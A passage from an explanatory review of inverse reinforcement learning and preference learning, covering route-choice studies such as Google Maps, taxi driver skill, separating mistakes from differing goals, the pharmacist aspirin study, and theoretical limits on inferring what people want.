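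The table compares the learned reward function with two simpler ways of choosing a route. The penalties discourage things like U-turns and unpaved roads. An exact match means the suggested route is identical to the one the driver took. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Trips | Suggested route | Exact matches | Average overlap |
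|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | Fastest | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| | Fastest, with hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| | Learned reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers, nine cities | Fastest | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| | Fastest, with hand-set penalties | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| | Learned reward | 55.6% | 75.9% |

*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) summarises these results as a 16–24% improvement in global route quality. The percentages are relative increases in exact matches over the existing system. In absolute terms, about seven more car trips in every hundred matched. The 24% applies to mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers had data from only part of the world.

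Just over half of the improvement for cars came from giving every road segment its own score. In the nine cities where the researchers compared methods, the hand-set penalties matched 42.7% of car trips. A neural network that scored roads by general features, such as speed limit and surface, matched 46.3%. Adding the segment scores raised this to 50.3%.

Some of these scores correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Many drivers used the road anyway, and the method learned to recommend it. This is useful for navigation, but it means the learned reward function reflects map errors as well as drivers' preferences. A high score for one road also doesn't show why people like it, so it can't help predict whether they would like a new road.

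### What a match with real routes measures

A good suggestion can fail to match what the driver did. Suppose an app always suggested the shortcut to the cab driver, the commuter and the visitor. Its suggestions would match 71% of their pooled trips and count as wrong on the other 29%, although the shortcut was better every time. If most drivers took the slow road, an app could raise its score by suggesting the slow road.

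Disagreement among drivers also limits the score. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two places they knew, in situations such as rush hour or after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, so an app that suggested one route to everybody could have matched at most 38% of their choices. No more than two chose the route that Google Maps suggested at the time.

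An exact match is also a strict standard. A route of 100 segments fails if one segment differs, even because of a GPS error. Ziebart and colleagues counted a 90% match as a success partly for this reason. On Google's more lenient measure, average overlap, the learned reward improved car routes by only three percentage points.

A more informative test would give different drivers different suggestions and compare how their trips turn out. Barnes mentions live experiments of this kind, in which the learned reward brought "intuitive wins" for users, but gives no figures.

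### Routes that the app suggested

Google's data came from drivers in navigation mode, so the app had already suggested a route to most of them. Tran and colleagues object that because a platform selected these routes, they may not reveal what the population prefers.

Suppose an app suggests the main road, and 70% of drivers automatically follow the suggestion. The other 30% decide for themselves, and nine out of ten of them take the shortcut. The app records 73% of trips on the main road. A method that pools these trips infers that drivers prefer the main road, so the app suggests it again. Testing on new trips would not expose the error, because those drivers also received the old suggestion. If the app had suggested the shortcut instead, it would have recorded 97% of trips on the shortcut.

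Google's users evidently did not follow every suggestion, since otherwise the app could not have learned about the gate in Nottingham. Barnes and colleagues considered choosing among the roughly five routes that Google Maps offers for a trip, but rejected the idea partly because the route the driver took was often not among them. We can't tell from either fact how many of the recorded trips simply followed the app.

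An app that stored its suggestions alongside the trips could look separately at drivers who didn't follow the suggestions. In the example, nearly all of these drivers took the shortcut, which would point to the right answer. However, a driver can also leave the suggested route by missing a turn, so the app would still have to distinguish local knowledge from mistakes. It could learn more by occasionally choosing at random which of several similarly good routes to suggest.

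### Comparing skilled and unskilled drivers

Castro and colleagues proposed using the contrast between good and poor performers in GPS and phone data. Their study of taxis in Hangzhou comes closest to testing the idea on real traces. They had a year of records from 5,000 drivers but used only the 30 they had ranked. They did not train a version on only the ten best, so we can't tell whether including the other 20 improved the result.

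The researchers did make that comparison in a simulated grid, where learning from ranked demonstrators gave a policy at least 20% better than learning from the expert alone. Even rows were better than odd ones, but the expert's behaviour did not reveal this. The researchers gave the weaker demonstrators habits that differed in this respect, such as following the odd rows and avoiding the even ones. Differences among real taxi drivers may not reveal what the expert's behaviour leaves out.

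Other studies confirm that drivers' performance varies widely. *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that the top taxi drivers in Shenzhen earned three to four times as much per hour as the bottom ones. Drivers who started in July 2016 raised their hourly earnings by up to 25% within six months, while experienced drivers' hourly earnings hardly changed.

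Pan and colleagues then used IRL to estimate each driver's preferences month by month. Drivers who were improving kept much the same preferences about working hours and distance from home, but their preferences about things like traffic, trip length and closeness to the railway station changed. Yet these drivers probably wanted a good income throughout. A newcomer may avoid the station only because they don't know how quickly the taxi queue moves there. When they learn this and start going, the estimates will show a new preference for the station, although only the driver's knowledge has changed.

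This study doesn't measure the value of less skilled drivers either. Pan and colleagues selected the highest earners because their method requires behaviour that has already settled, so it also fits poorly with drivers who are still learning.

*Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium* (2020) compares new taxi drivers with experienced ones over several years. It measures how far each driver departs from a strategy under which extra effort earns the same everywhere in the city. New drivers who stayed for at least a year moved markedly closer to this strategy in their second year. But those who stayed longest were already closer to it than other new drivers when they started. Part of the gap between new and experienced drivers therefore comes from weaker drivers leaving the job, which matters if years of experience are used to measure skill.

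Most studies do not use such differences. *Optimal Passenger-Seeking Policies on E-hailing Platforms* (2019) uses traces from 44,160 vehicles of the ride-hailing company Didi in Beijing. It acknowledges that some drivers may be inexperienced and have poor judgment about where to go next, but trains its model on all the drivers together.

Cleaning the data can also remove the mistakes that a method for unequal skill would need. Ziebart and colleagues, like Google, discarded trips with too many loops. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), a study of Shanghai taxis, dropped every trip that used the same road segment twice. This is reasonable because a loop may be a GPS error or a driver looking for parking. But lost drivers also go round in circles, so these filters remove some of the clearest signs of low skill.

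These studies show that skill varies among drivers and that pooled data can improve a navigation app. They do not show whether less skilled drivers add information about what people value, because none of the studies trains the same method on real traces with and without those drivers and compares the results.

### From single trips to whole days

More recent work extends IRL from routes to daily schedules. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Singapore travel survey that records what people were doing as well as where they went. The study divides the day into short intervals, such as 15 minutes. At each interval, the person continues the current activity, travels or starts another activity. The model bases this choice on the time of day, the current activity and how long it has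 lasted, the number of activities so far and the time since the person left home.

The reward function also depends on characteristics such as age and income, so different groups can value the same activity differently. However, the method assumes that people behave nearly optimally. If older people often take an inconvenient bus because nobody has told them about a better one, the model may infer a preference for the inconvenient one.

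Tran and colleagues' review, which covers work up to August 2026, describes similar studies using surveys and mobile-phone signals. Phone signals cover more people for longer but give only a rough idea of what anyone was doing. Surveys can record the purpose of each trip, but they rely on memory and usually cover only a day or two. Tran and colleagues recommend combining the two. One study in their review combined a survey with smart-card records for public transport in two cities. It reconstructed how passenger flow changes over time, and its results held up on data not used for fitting, although many different sets of individual preferences could produce the same flow.

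Researchers are also becoming more interested in individual drivers. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) aims to reproduce the routes a particular person takes. According to the paper, most learning methods still focus on the general distribution of routes between two places, the choice of the next road, or hidden reward functions.

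Tran and colleagues find good evidence across this work that the models can predict behaviour, but little evidence about real interventions, such as a new toll. Few studies therefore test whether a learned reward function describes something stable about people.

### What the records leave out

A GPS trace shows where a driver went but not why, and the reason may have nothing to do with traffic. It also doesn't show what the driver knew. Ziebart and colleagues asked their taxi drivers what influenced their routes, and accidents and roadworks ranked highest. A driver who hears about an accident on the radio and turns off early seems to have chosen an odd route if the record doesn't include the accident. Adding traffic reports to the record helps only partly, because not every driver will have heard them.

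The data also don't record which alternatives the driver considered. A map contains an enormous number of possible routes between two places, and a driver may have thought of only two. As described earlier, being wrong about someone's options can distort the inferred reward.

The data leave out people who don't own a phone, don't use the app or don't allow it to record their location. Suppose 60% of a city's drivers use an app and 80% of them prefer the faster of two roads, while only 30% of the other drivers do. Across all drivers, 60% prefer the faster road, but the app's records show 80%, and collecting more trips from the same users doesn't change this. Tran and colleagues recommend separately modelling how people come to be in the data and checking the results against an independent survey.

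Navigation mode probably adds another distortion, because people tend to turn it on when they are unsure of the way and leave it off on roads they know. A crowd of specialists can outperform any of its members if each supplies most of the data about what they know best. Navigation mode may reverse that pattern, with visitors supplying many of the trips through a neighbourhood and residents supplying few.

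### Snapshots and long records

A company may have millions of trips and still have only a short record of each person. This makes it hard to learn about goals that take months or years to reach. Suppose a warehouse worker drives across the city four evenings a week to train as a nurse. A two-week record would show long drives to a college but not the job the worker hopes to get. A reward function that values time at the college for its own sake would therefore fit the record as well as one that values becoming a nurse.

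Snapshots of many people don't solve the problem. In the same two weeks, a second student might be sitting the final exam and a third might already be driving to work at the hospital. All three have the same goal, but in the data they look like people who want different things because they are at different stages of reaching it.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the share of trips on a shortcut rises from 60% to 65% between two snapshots, 5% of drivers may have discovered it, or 15% may have discovered it while another 10% gave up on it. Economists prefer to answer such questions with *panel data*, which follow the same people over time.

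Even a long record may not reveal a person's goal if the method only has to predict behaviour. If a worker attends classes on 200 evenings and then takes one exam, a model in which the worker enjoys the classes could correctly predict everything except the exam. A model that includes the true goal has to get many details of the plan right, and a few errors could make its predictions worse than those of the wrong model. The record may also lack the evidence that would identify the true goal, since a phone can record the drive to the exam but not the pay rise that follows.

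### Linking one person's trips

To estimate skill, we also need to know which trips came from the same person. Suppose drivers take the shortcut on 62% of trips. Every driver might take it 62% of the time, as the commuter does, or 62% of drivers might always take it while the rest never do. If the trips aren't labeled by driver, both cases produce the same data.

Two linked trips per person are enough to tell these crowds apart, because a driver's two trips always match in the second crowd but match only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²) in the first. Estimating one driver's skill takes many more trips. The methods that estimate skill from unlabelled behaviour, and the check that compares the ratios of drivers' log-odds, all depend on knowing which trips belong to the same driver.

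Taxi data often include a vehicle number in each record, but that number doesn't always identify a single driver. Some of the drivers in the Pittsburgh study shared a taxi and its GPS device, so a skill score for that device would have combined two people's driving. A shared family phone or car could cause the same problem.

Linked trips also reveal a lot about the person who made them, even when names are removed from the data. Pan and colleagues worked out from the GPS records where each taxi driver lived, and used the distance from home as one of their features.

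A few places may be enough to identify someone. A city of a million people with 1,000 neighbourhoods of equal size would have 1,000 residents in each. If no two residents of a neighbourhood worked in the same neighbourhood, knowing which neighbourhoods someone lives and works in would identify them. In real cities, jobs cluster in a few districts, so many people share both places with others, but a third regular stop, such as a school or a gym, would separate many of them.

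Tran and colleagues say that linked mobility traces make people highly identifiable, and advise researchers to link as few records to individuals as possible. This conflicts directly with estimating each person's skill. Google's method avoids the conflict by learning one reward function per region from trips without identifiers. Barnes and colleagues mention personalisation only as a possible next step.

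A company could reduce the conflict by giving each phone a random label that changes every month. That would allow rough estimates of skill but break up the long records needed to understand people's plans, and a month of trips may still reveal a home address. Another option is to do the calculation on the phone. The updates in IRLEED, which estimates each person's precision and bias, use only the difference between that person's average trip features and the model's prediction. In principle, a phone could compute this difference and send it without the routes. But even averages can reveal something about a person, and a company that never sees the routes would find it harder to check whether someone with a low skill score drives badly or wants something else.

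## Telling lack of skill from different goals

A driver may get a low skill score because they make mistakes, or because they want something the score doesn't measure. Most methods for estimating skill, including the recent one in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume the second never happens.

### How a taste becomes a mistake

Two drivers, A and B, regularly choose between a faster road and a slower one at two places, a market and a river. At the market, the roads differ only in time. At the river, the slower road also has a view, which B enjoys. The table shows the share of trips on which each driver takes the faster road.

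| | Market | River |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 90% | 90% |
| Driver B | 90% | 10% |

B is as skilled as A, since each of them takes the road they prefer 90% of the time at both places.

Suppose we fit a model with one shared reward and a separate β for each driver, and there are so many drivers like A that their choices determine the shared reward. The faster road then appears equally valuable at both places, so B's β has to produce the same percentage at both. The best fit to 90% and 10% is 50%, which requires a β of zero, meaning that in the model B chooses at random.

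This error also affects what the method learns from everyone else. Suppose one driver in ten is like B. If we pool the trips, drivers take the faster road 82% of the time at the river and 90% at the market, so the view still has some influence on the reward. If we weight each driver by β, these drivers' trips get no weight, and the figure at the river rises to 90%. Weighting by estimated skill can therefore discard more of a minority's preferences than pooling does.

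More flexible models of skill don't solve the problem. ILEED can let skill vary by situation, but it would then rate B as skilled at the market and unskilled at the river. IRLEED would record B's preference for the view as a bias, and the model of like-minded teachers would treat it as noise around the shared reward. The ratio of the two drivers' log-odds is 1 at the market and −1 at the river, which would show that something is wrong. But B's record would look the same if B had never noticed the turning for the faster road.

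### Grouping demonstrators by goal

The opposite approach is to assume that people differ in their goals. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, contrast their method with much of the earlier work on multiple experts, which assumed one shared reward and differences in reliability. They sort trips into groups and learn a reward function for each group, using the same kind of loop as Dawid and Skene. The first step estimates the probability that trip i belongs to group j:

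z_ij ∝ ρ_j × (product of P_j(a | s) over every choice in trip i)

where ρ_j is the share of all trips in group j, and P_j is the Boltzmann policy for that group's reward. The second step updates each ρ_j and runs IRL once per group, counting each trip in proportion to z_ij.

Suppose the loop has found a large group that chooses the faster road over the river road 90% of the time, and a small group, with a tenth of the trips, that does so 10% of the time. A single trip on the river road is equally likely to have come from either group, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Three such choices in a row would be 99% likely to have come from the small group. Long trips help because they contain many choices, and linking one person's trips helps for the same reason. However, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues group trips rather than people, since the same driver may drive carefully to the shops one day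 and rush to a meeting the next.

One test of the method used a simulated motorway game in which a volunteer imitated four types of driver. One type avoided collisions and stayed on the road, and another avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. The other two hit every car they could, with or without leaving the road. If all four were assumed to share one reward, the last two would look like terrible drivers, although they were good at what they were trying to do. The method was then given a new recording of one type and scored on how well it could drive by that type's standards. Grouping the earlier recordings worked better than ignoring them or mixing them all together.

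In this test the goals differed and the skill presumably didn't, which is the reverse of most tests of skill estimation. The method uses the same β for everyone, so it can only attribute differences in behavior to goals. A careless driver who takes the faster road only 60% of the time would end up in a group that values time about a fifth as much as driver A does. Visitors who follow the tourist signs would form a group that likes signposted roads.

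Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, infer a separate reward function and β for each demonstration instead of using groups. They assume that all the reward functions come from a common distribution, which they also estimate. What they learn about one driver therefore helps them interpret the next, even if the two want somewhat different things. In simulations with a single 50-step demonstration per task, this approach improved as the number of tasks grew, while a version that assumed one common reward slowly got worse. They approximate the calculation by random sampling. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes the exact calculation as intractable even for toy problems.

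Giving each demonstrator a personal reward and a personal β doesn't fully separate skill from goals, because choices depend only on the product of reward and β. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf require each reward function to add up to 1, which rules out some combinations but still leaves more than one. Driver A, choosing between two roads, takes the faster one 90% of the time. This fits a β of 2.2 with all the reward on the faster road, and it fits a β of 4.4 equally well with the reward split 75 to 25. The choice between these explanations depends on the assumed distributions. The paper describes experts with "different preferences and biases", and either kind of difference would end up in the inferred reward.

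Another difficulty is choosing the number of groups. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set it in advance. In one test they allowed five groups for two kinds of behaviour, and got two distinct policies and three duplicates. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a statistical model that can add groups as the data require. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone and Oliehoek, 2026) first groups trips by how similar the behaviour is, then learns a reward for each group. This method beat an earlier one that needs the true number of groups. But lost drivers also behave alike, so grouping by behaviour could lead the method to treat driving in circles as their goal.

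It can be hard to tell from the data whether demonstrators have more than one goal, because a model with a single goal can fit demonstrators with two goals almost as well as the correct model does. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of drivers who take a longer route for the scenery. They simulated travellers on a small grid, half of whom liked grass and half of whom liked rocks, and fitted models with one group and with two. The average log-likelihood per trip was −203.73 with one group and −203.70 with two. The difference was statistically significant over 50 repetitions, but the two-group model made the average trip only about 3% more probable.

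Few methods allow for differences in both goals and skill. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, does so with records from hospitals and a tutoring program. Adding weaker demonstrations made the learned policies worse when the method ignored their quality, and better when it ranked them by quality. In tutoring, a test of how much each student learned can measure quality without relying on the inferred reward, though there is no such test for a completed car journey. Using the test this way assumes that the students wanted to learn and not, say, to finish early.

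### Noise as reasons nobody recorded

Perhaps the commuter who takes the slower road on 38% of trips never makes a mistake. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that drivers do not choose their routes by chance. They study drivers in Fortaleza, Brazil, where 272 roadside sensors record passing number plates, and start from the *random-utility model*, which economists use to explain choices:

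R(a) = r(a) + ε(a)

Here R(a) is the full reward of road a to the driver, r(a) is the part that an observer can calculate, and ε(a) covers everything else the driver takes into account, such as an errand on the way. The driver always takes the road with the highest R. The observer can't see ε, so the choices look random. If the ε values are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each road is

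P(a) ∝ exp(r(a) / α)

where α measures how much the unseen reasons vary. This is the Boltzmann formula with 1/α in place of β. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of their model. A low β may therefore mean that the observer has recorded little of what matters to the driver.

The two readings fit the same choices but lead to opposite advice. The commuter's β of 0.1 per minute corresponds to an α of 10 minutes. If the noise consists of mistakes, sending the commuter down the shortcut every time saves 1.9 minutes per trip. If it consists of good reasons, we can use a standard result for this model, which gives the average reward of someone who always picks the best option:

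α · log [ sum of exp(r(a) / α) over every road a ]

For the commuter, this comes to −15.3, compared with −20 for always taking the shortcut. An app that always sent the commuter by the shortcut would then leave them worse off by the equivalent of 4.7 minutes per trip.

A rough way to check which reading is more plausible is to look at how large the unseen reasons would have to be. To explain the commuter's choices, the difference between the two roads' unseen values must have a standard deviation of about 18 minutes. That is believable for someone who often has errands on the way, but not for someone who drives straight to work and chooses between two similar roads. For the cab driver, whose β is 1, the standard deviation is only 1.8 minutes.

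Recording more of the commuter's reasons would be a better way to tell lack of skill from different goals. If the commuter takes the main road only on days with a child to drop off, adding school runs to the data removes that apparent randomness, while any missed turns remain unexplained. The usual form of the model also assumes that unrecorded reasons are independent from one choice to the next, which fits errands better than a lasting fondness for the river.

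### Raters who disagree

*Preference learning*, which fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of options, faces a similar problem when it combines the judgments of many raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but that the model can't observe. This includes who the rater is, what the rater was told to look for, and random errors of judgment. The paper's mathematics represents differences in taste and errors of judgment with the same variable.

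They prove that when the model learns from every pair of options equally often, it ranks the options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. The Borda count reflects how many people prefer an option but not how strongly they prefer it. In one of their examples, students use a chatbot for advice on applying to college. Most come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 20 points. Including the information gains users 3.2 points on average, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the model learns to omit it.

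If the poorer students gained only 2 points, every comparison would still come out the same way, but including the information would now lead to an average loss of 0.4 points. No method could distinguish the two cases from the comparisons alone, however many it had. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any learning method will, in some cases, rank options differently from their average value to people, even with unlimited comparisons. They also prove that the ranking is correct when hidden context adds the same kind of independent, reasonably well-behaved noise to every option. Random slips might meet this condition, but a taste for river views does not, since it raises the value of only some roads.

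As a partial remedy, they learn a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They then calculate the share of all variation in the scores that the options themselves explain:

r² = variation between options / (variation between options + average variation within an option)

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness judgments and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgments, but only 0.53 for the two combined. It detected the conflict without being given the instructions each rater had received. However, a low r² does not identify the cause. In a separate simulation, they made some options much more variable than others, and explained that this could represent either irrationality or unobserved variables.

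Newer work tries to represent the disagreement in more detail. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward models together on crowdsourced comparisons of simulated robot movements, and blends their scores differently for each clip. The method had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, although no method was best on every task. The blend depends on the clip and not on the rater, so each clip still gets one score for everybody, even if half of the raters prefer a fast movement and half prefer a smooth one.

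### What pharmacists buy

Economics has a better example of how comparing experts with everyone else can separate mistakes from tastes. In 2013, an American pharmacy chain sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. Someone who buys Bayer may wrongly think it works better, or may find the familiar brand reassuring. To separate these explanations, *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) looked at what people who know about medicines buy for their own households.

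In their model, a household buys the national brand if

perceived extra value ≥ extra price

and a fully informed household perceives the true value. Suppose pharmacists won't pay the extra $4.30 for Bayer. Its true extra value must then be below $4.30, and anyone with the same tastes who does pay is making a mistake. The size of the mistake is $4.30 minus the true value.

The data came from households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases from 2004 to 2011. In surveys, people also gave their occupations and tried to name the active ingredients of five headache remedies. The average respondent got 59% of the ingredients right, and pharmacists got 89%. National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache remedies but 9% of those that pharmacists bought. With income, other household characteristics, and where and when people shopped held constant, being a pharmacist or physician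 raised the chance of buying the store's own brand by 15 percentage points. For salt, sugar and baking soda, being a chef raised it by 12 points.

The argument assumes that experts and other shoppers would value the brands equally if they were equally well informed, which is much like the shared-reward assumption. To support this, Bronnenberg and colleagues compared only products that matched on every recorded feature except brand and package size. They also found that health professionals resembled other shoppers in which active ingredients they chose and whether they chose tablets or other forms, which makes it more plausible that their unrecorded tastes are similar too. Among people without a current job, the effect of having been a pharmacist or physician was almost as large (14 points), so free samples and staff discounts are unlikely to explain the effect. The researchers add that any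 remaining difference in taste would probably work against their result, because doctors should, if anything, care more about the quality of medicine.

Their most persuasive evidence comes from shoppers who named every ingredient correctly and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe. In this group, the effect of being a pharmacist or physician fell from 15 points to 3, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the gap came from different tastes, it should have remained. Pharmacists and physicians were also no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt and sugar, so general thrift doesn't explain the result. Chefs fit this pattern less well because they were 11 points more likely to buy store-brand headache remedies. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of chefs' knowledge carries over, but thrift could also explain the difference.

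The method fails if believing in Bayer makes the drug work better, because the brand is then really worth more to people who believe in it, and informing them would make them worse off. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and note that drug brands are known to have placebo effects.

The study had two advantages over the driving data described earlier. It measured expertise by occupation and a quiz, independently of purchases, and it could compare products with the same contents. Experts' choices differed much less from other people's when the products differed more in taste. Across 241 types of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average.

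A similar study could compare cab drivers' off-duty trips in their own cars with their neighbours' trips between the same places. It would have to concentrate on roads that differ in little except time, such as those at the market, where a difference between the two groups' choices would suggest that the neighbours lack knowledge. At the river, where the roads differ in other ways too, the groups might choose differently for many reasons, including different goals. The comparison would also miss any mistake that the cab drivers share.

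### Evidence that separates skill from goals

To find out why a driver takes the river road, we usually need to change the driver's situation or ask the driver. The table compares how three drivers would probably respond.

| | Careless driver | Driver who doesn't know the faster road | Driver who likes the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more trips | Uses both roads | Keeps to the river road | Keeps to the river road |
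| Show both travel times | Changes little | Switches | Stays |
| Give practice and feedback | Makes fewer slips | Switches | Stays |
| Delay traffic on the river road | Switches somewhat more often | Stays at first | Switches when the delay outweighs the view |
| Ask how long the faster road takes | Knows | Doesn't know | Knows |

Repeated choices are the easiest evidence to collect, because phones already record them, and they can separate slips from lasting differences between people. Yuan and colleagues similarly distinguish a rater who judges the same pair differently on two occasions from two raters who disagree. But ignorance can last as long as a preference, so the first row of the table doesn't separate the second driver from the third. Experience may eventually separate them. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that households that bought more headache remedies were more likely to choose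 store brands, as we would expect if people learn from use. They left the amount bought out of their main analysis because it also depends on preferences.

Changing what people know is a more direct test, especially if an app shows travel times to a random half of its users and compares the two halves. A driver who switches was probably uninformed. One who doesn't may like the river, distrust the app or ignore the screen. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Cox, Coney and Ruppe, in which telling shoppers that active ingredients were similar had no discernible effect on their choices. The pharmacists' purchases make it hard to believe that people simply like the brands, as that result would suggest on its own. Experts may differ from other shoppers more in knowing which facts matter than in which facts they have heard.

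Training could supply that kind of understanding, but its effects are harder to interpret. Drivers who take a course that rewards early arrival may learn to find the faster road, or they may come to believe that speed matters most. Comparing people who chose to train with people who didn't is even less reliable, because the two groups may have wanted different things from the start. Assigning the training at random would remove that problem, but the training could still change what drivers value.

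The reasons people give may not match their choices, as in the web survey of drivers described earlier. Answers to factual questions are easier to check. Bronnenberg and colleagues asked shoppers to name an active ingredient, and an app could similarly ask drivers how long they think the other road takes. A driver who thinks it takes 40 minutes when it takes 20 has probably made a mistake. A driver who knows the correct time and still takes the river road on most days more likely does so because they like the river, although habit could produce the same answer and the same trips.

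## Mistakes that the whole crowd shares

Comparing drivers can show that some of them overlook a faster road, but only if other drivers take it. If every driver overlooks it, their shared mistake looks like a preference for the slower road.

Suppose one road at the harbour saves three minutes, but a misleading sign makes every driver expect it to take four minutes longer than it does. Drivers therefore think it is one minute slower than the alternative. At the bridge, one road also saves three minutes, and every driver knows it. The table shows how often a cab driver with a β of 1 and a commuter with a β of 0.1 take the faster road if they care only about time, with the log-odds in brackets.

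| | Bridge | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| True saving | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Saving that drivers expect | 3 minutes | −1 minute |
| Cab driver | 95% (3.0) | 27% (−1.0) |
| Commuter | 57% (0.3) | 48% (−0.1) |

The cab driver's log-odds are ten times the commuter's at both places, so the two drivers pass the check for a shared reward. We would conclude that the harbour road is a minute slower. In general, driver i's log-odds at place j are

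β_i · (Δ_j + b_j)

where Δ_j is the true difference between the roads and b_j is the error that everyone shares. Only the sum of the two affects anyone's choices, so no number of drivers can separate them.

When all the drivers share a mistake, giving more weight to the reliable ones makes us more confident in the wrong answer. At the harbour, the cab driver, who is more reliable than the commuter, takes the slower road on 73% of trips, compared with the commuter's 52%. A majority vote also picks the slower road. IRLEED allows each driver a personal bias but keeps those biases as small as it can, so it would treat a shared error as part of the reward common to all drivers.

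If one driver ignored the sign, we would know that drivers disagree about the harbour. To know who was right, we would still need independent evidence of their knowledge, like the pharmacists' training in the aspirin study.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

The harbour is a simple case of a general problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including all their biases and limitations. Together they produce the person's policy π:

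p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The table gives three planner-reward pairs that each perfectly explain a driver who always takes the shortcut, or anyone else who behaves consistently.

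| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Everything scores 0 | Does the same thing whatever the reward |
| Whatever the person does scores 1, anything else 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Whatever the person does scores −1, anything else 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Nobody would take these explanations seriously, but the behaviour does not rule them out. Nor does it rule out that people want the exact opposite of what we think. Define the reversed planner −p as one that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

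−p(−R) = p(R) = π

For a Boltzmann planner, this is the ambiguity about the sign of β described earlier. Watching the same person in a second city helps with the ambiguities that Amin and Singh studied, but it would not help with this one, because both pairs predict the same behaviour there too.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Because any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn that description into any of the pairs in the table, so they are all close to the simplest possible. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

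They also argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the ones in the table, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, people will pay different amounts for things after seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and one could object that the shortest program for human behaviour might itself contain something like goals and plans. Even then, we could not use simplicity to tell whether people want those goals or their opposites.

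Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring what people want requires *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rewards or planning that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### What more people add

With a crowd, we have one equation for each person i:

p_i(R) = π_i

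Each additional person adds a new policy to the data, but also a new unknown planner. Even if everyone shares the same reward, any reward function can fit the whole crowd's behaviour with suitable planners. Reversing the reward and every planner, for example, leaves all the behaviour unchanged.

To narrow down the reward, we have to restrict the planners we consider. If everyone follows the Boltzmann model, the only candidates left are the true reward and its reverse, apart from the scale and an added constant. If the cab driver's β is 1 and the commuter's is 0.1, reversing the reward changes these to −1 and −0.1. Under the reversed reward, the commuter is the better driver because the commuter favors bad choices less strongly.

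Knowing that the cab driver is better than the commuter therefore rules out the reversed reward. Knowing that either driver chooses better than chance also rules it out, because the data already fix the ratio between their β values. A small amount of outside information can determine the reward's direction even for a million drivers, just as LEOS-IL used a few expert answers to determine which behaviour to label good.

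The cab driver is the better driver overall, and both drivers have a positive β, but we still get the wrong answer about the harbour road. To correct it, we would need to know something about the harbour itself, such as a measured travel time.

A crowd can help with errors that vary between people in a way we can model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of economic and machine-learning methods, cites a result that we can identify both experts' rewards and how heavily they discount the future by observing experts who plan over different horizons. If they all planned over the same horizon, we would lose that contrast.

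### A complete record would not be enough

Even much more data or much better prediction may not solve the problem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2015) imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano argues that even this problem is far from solved.

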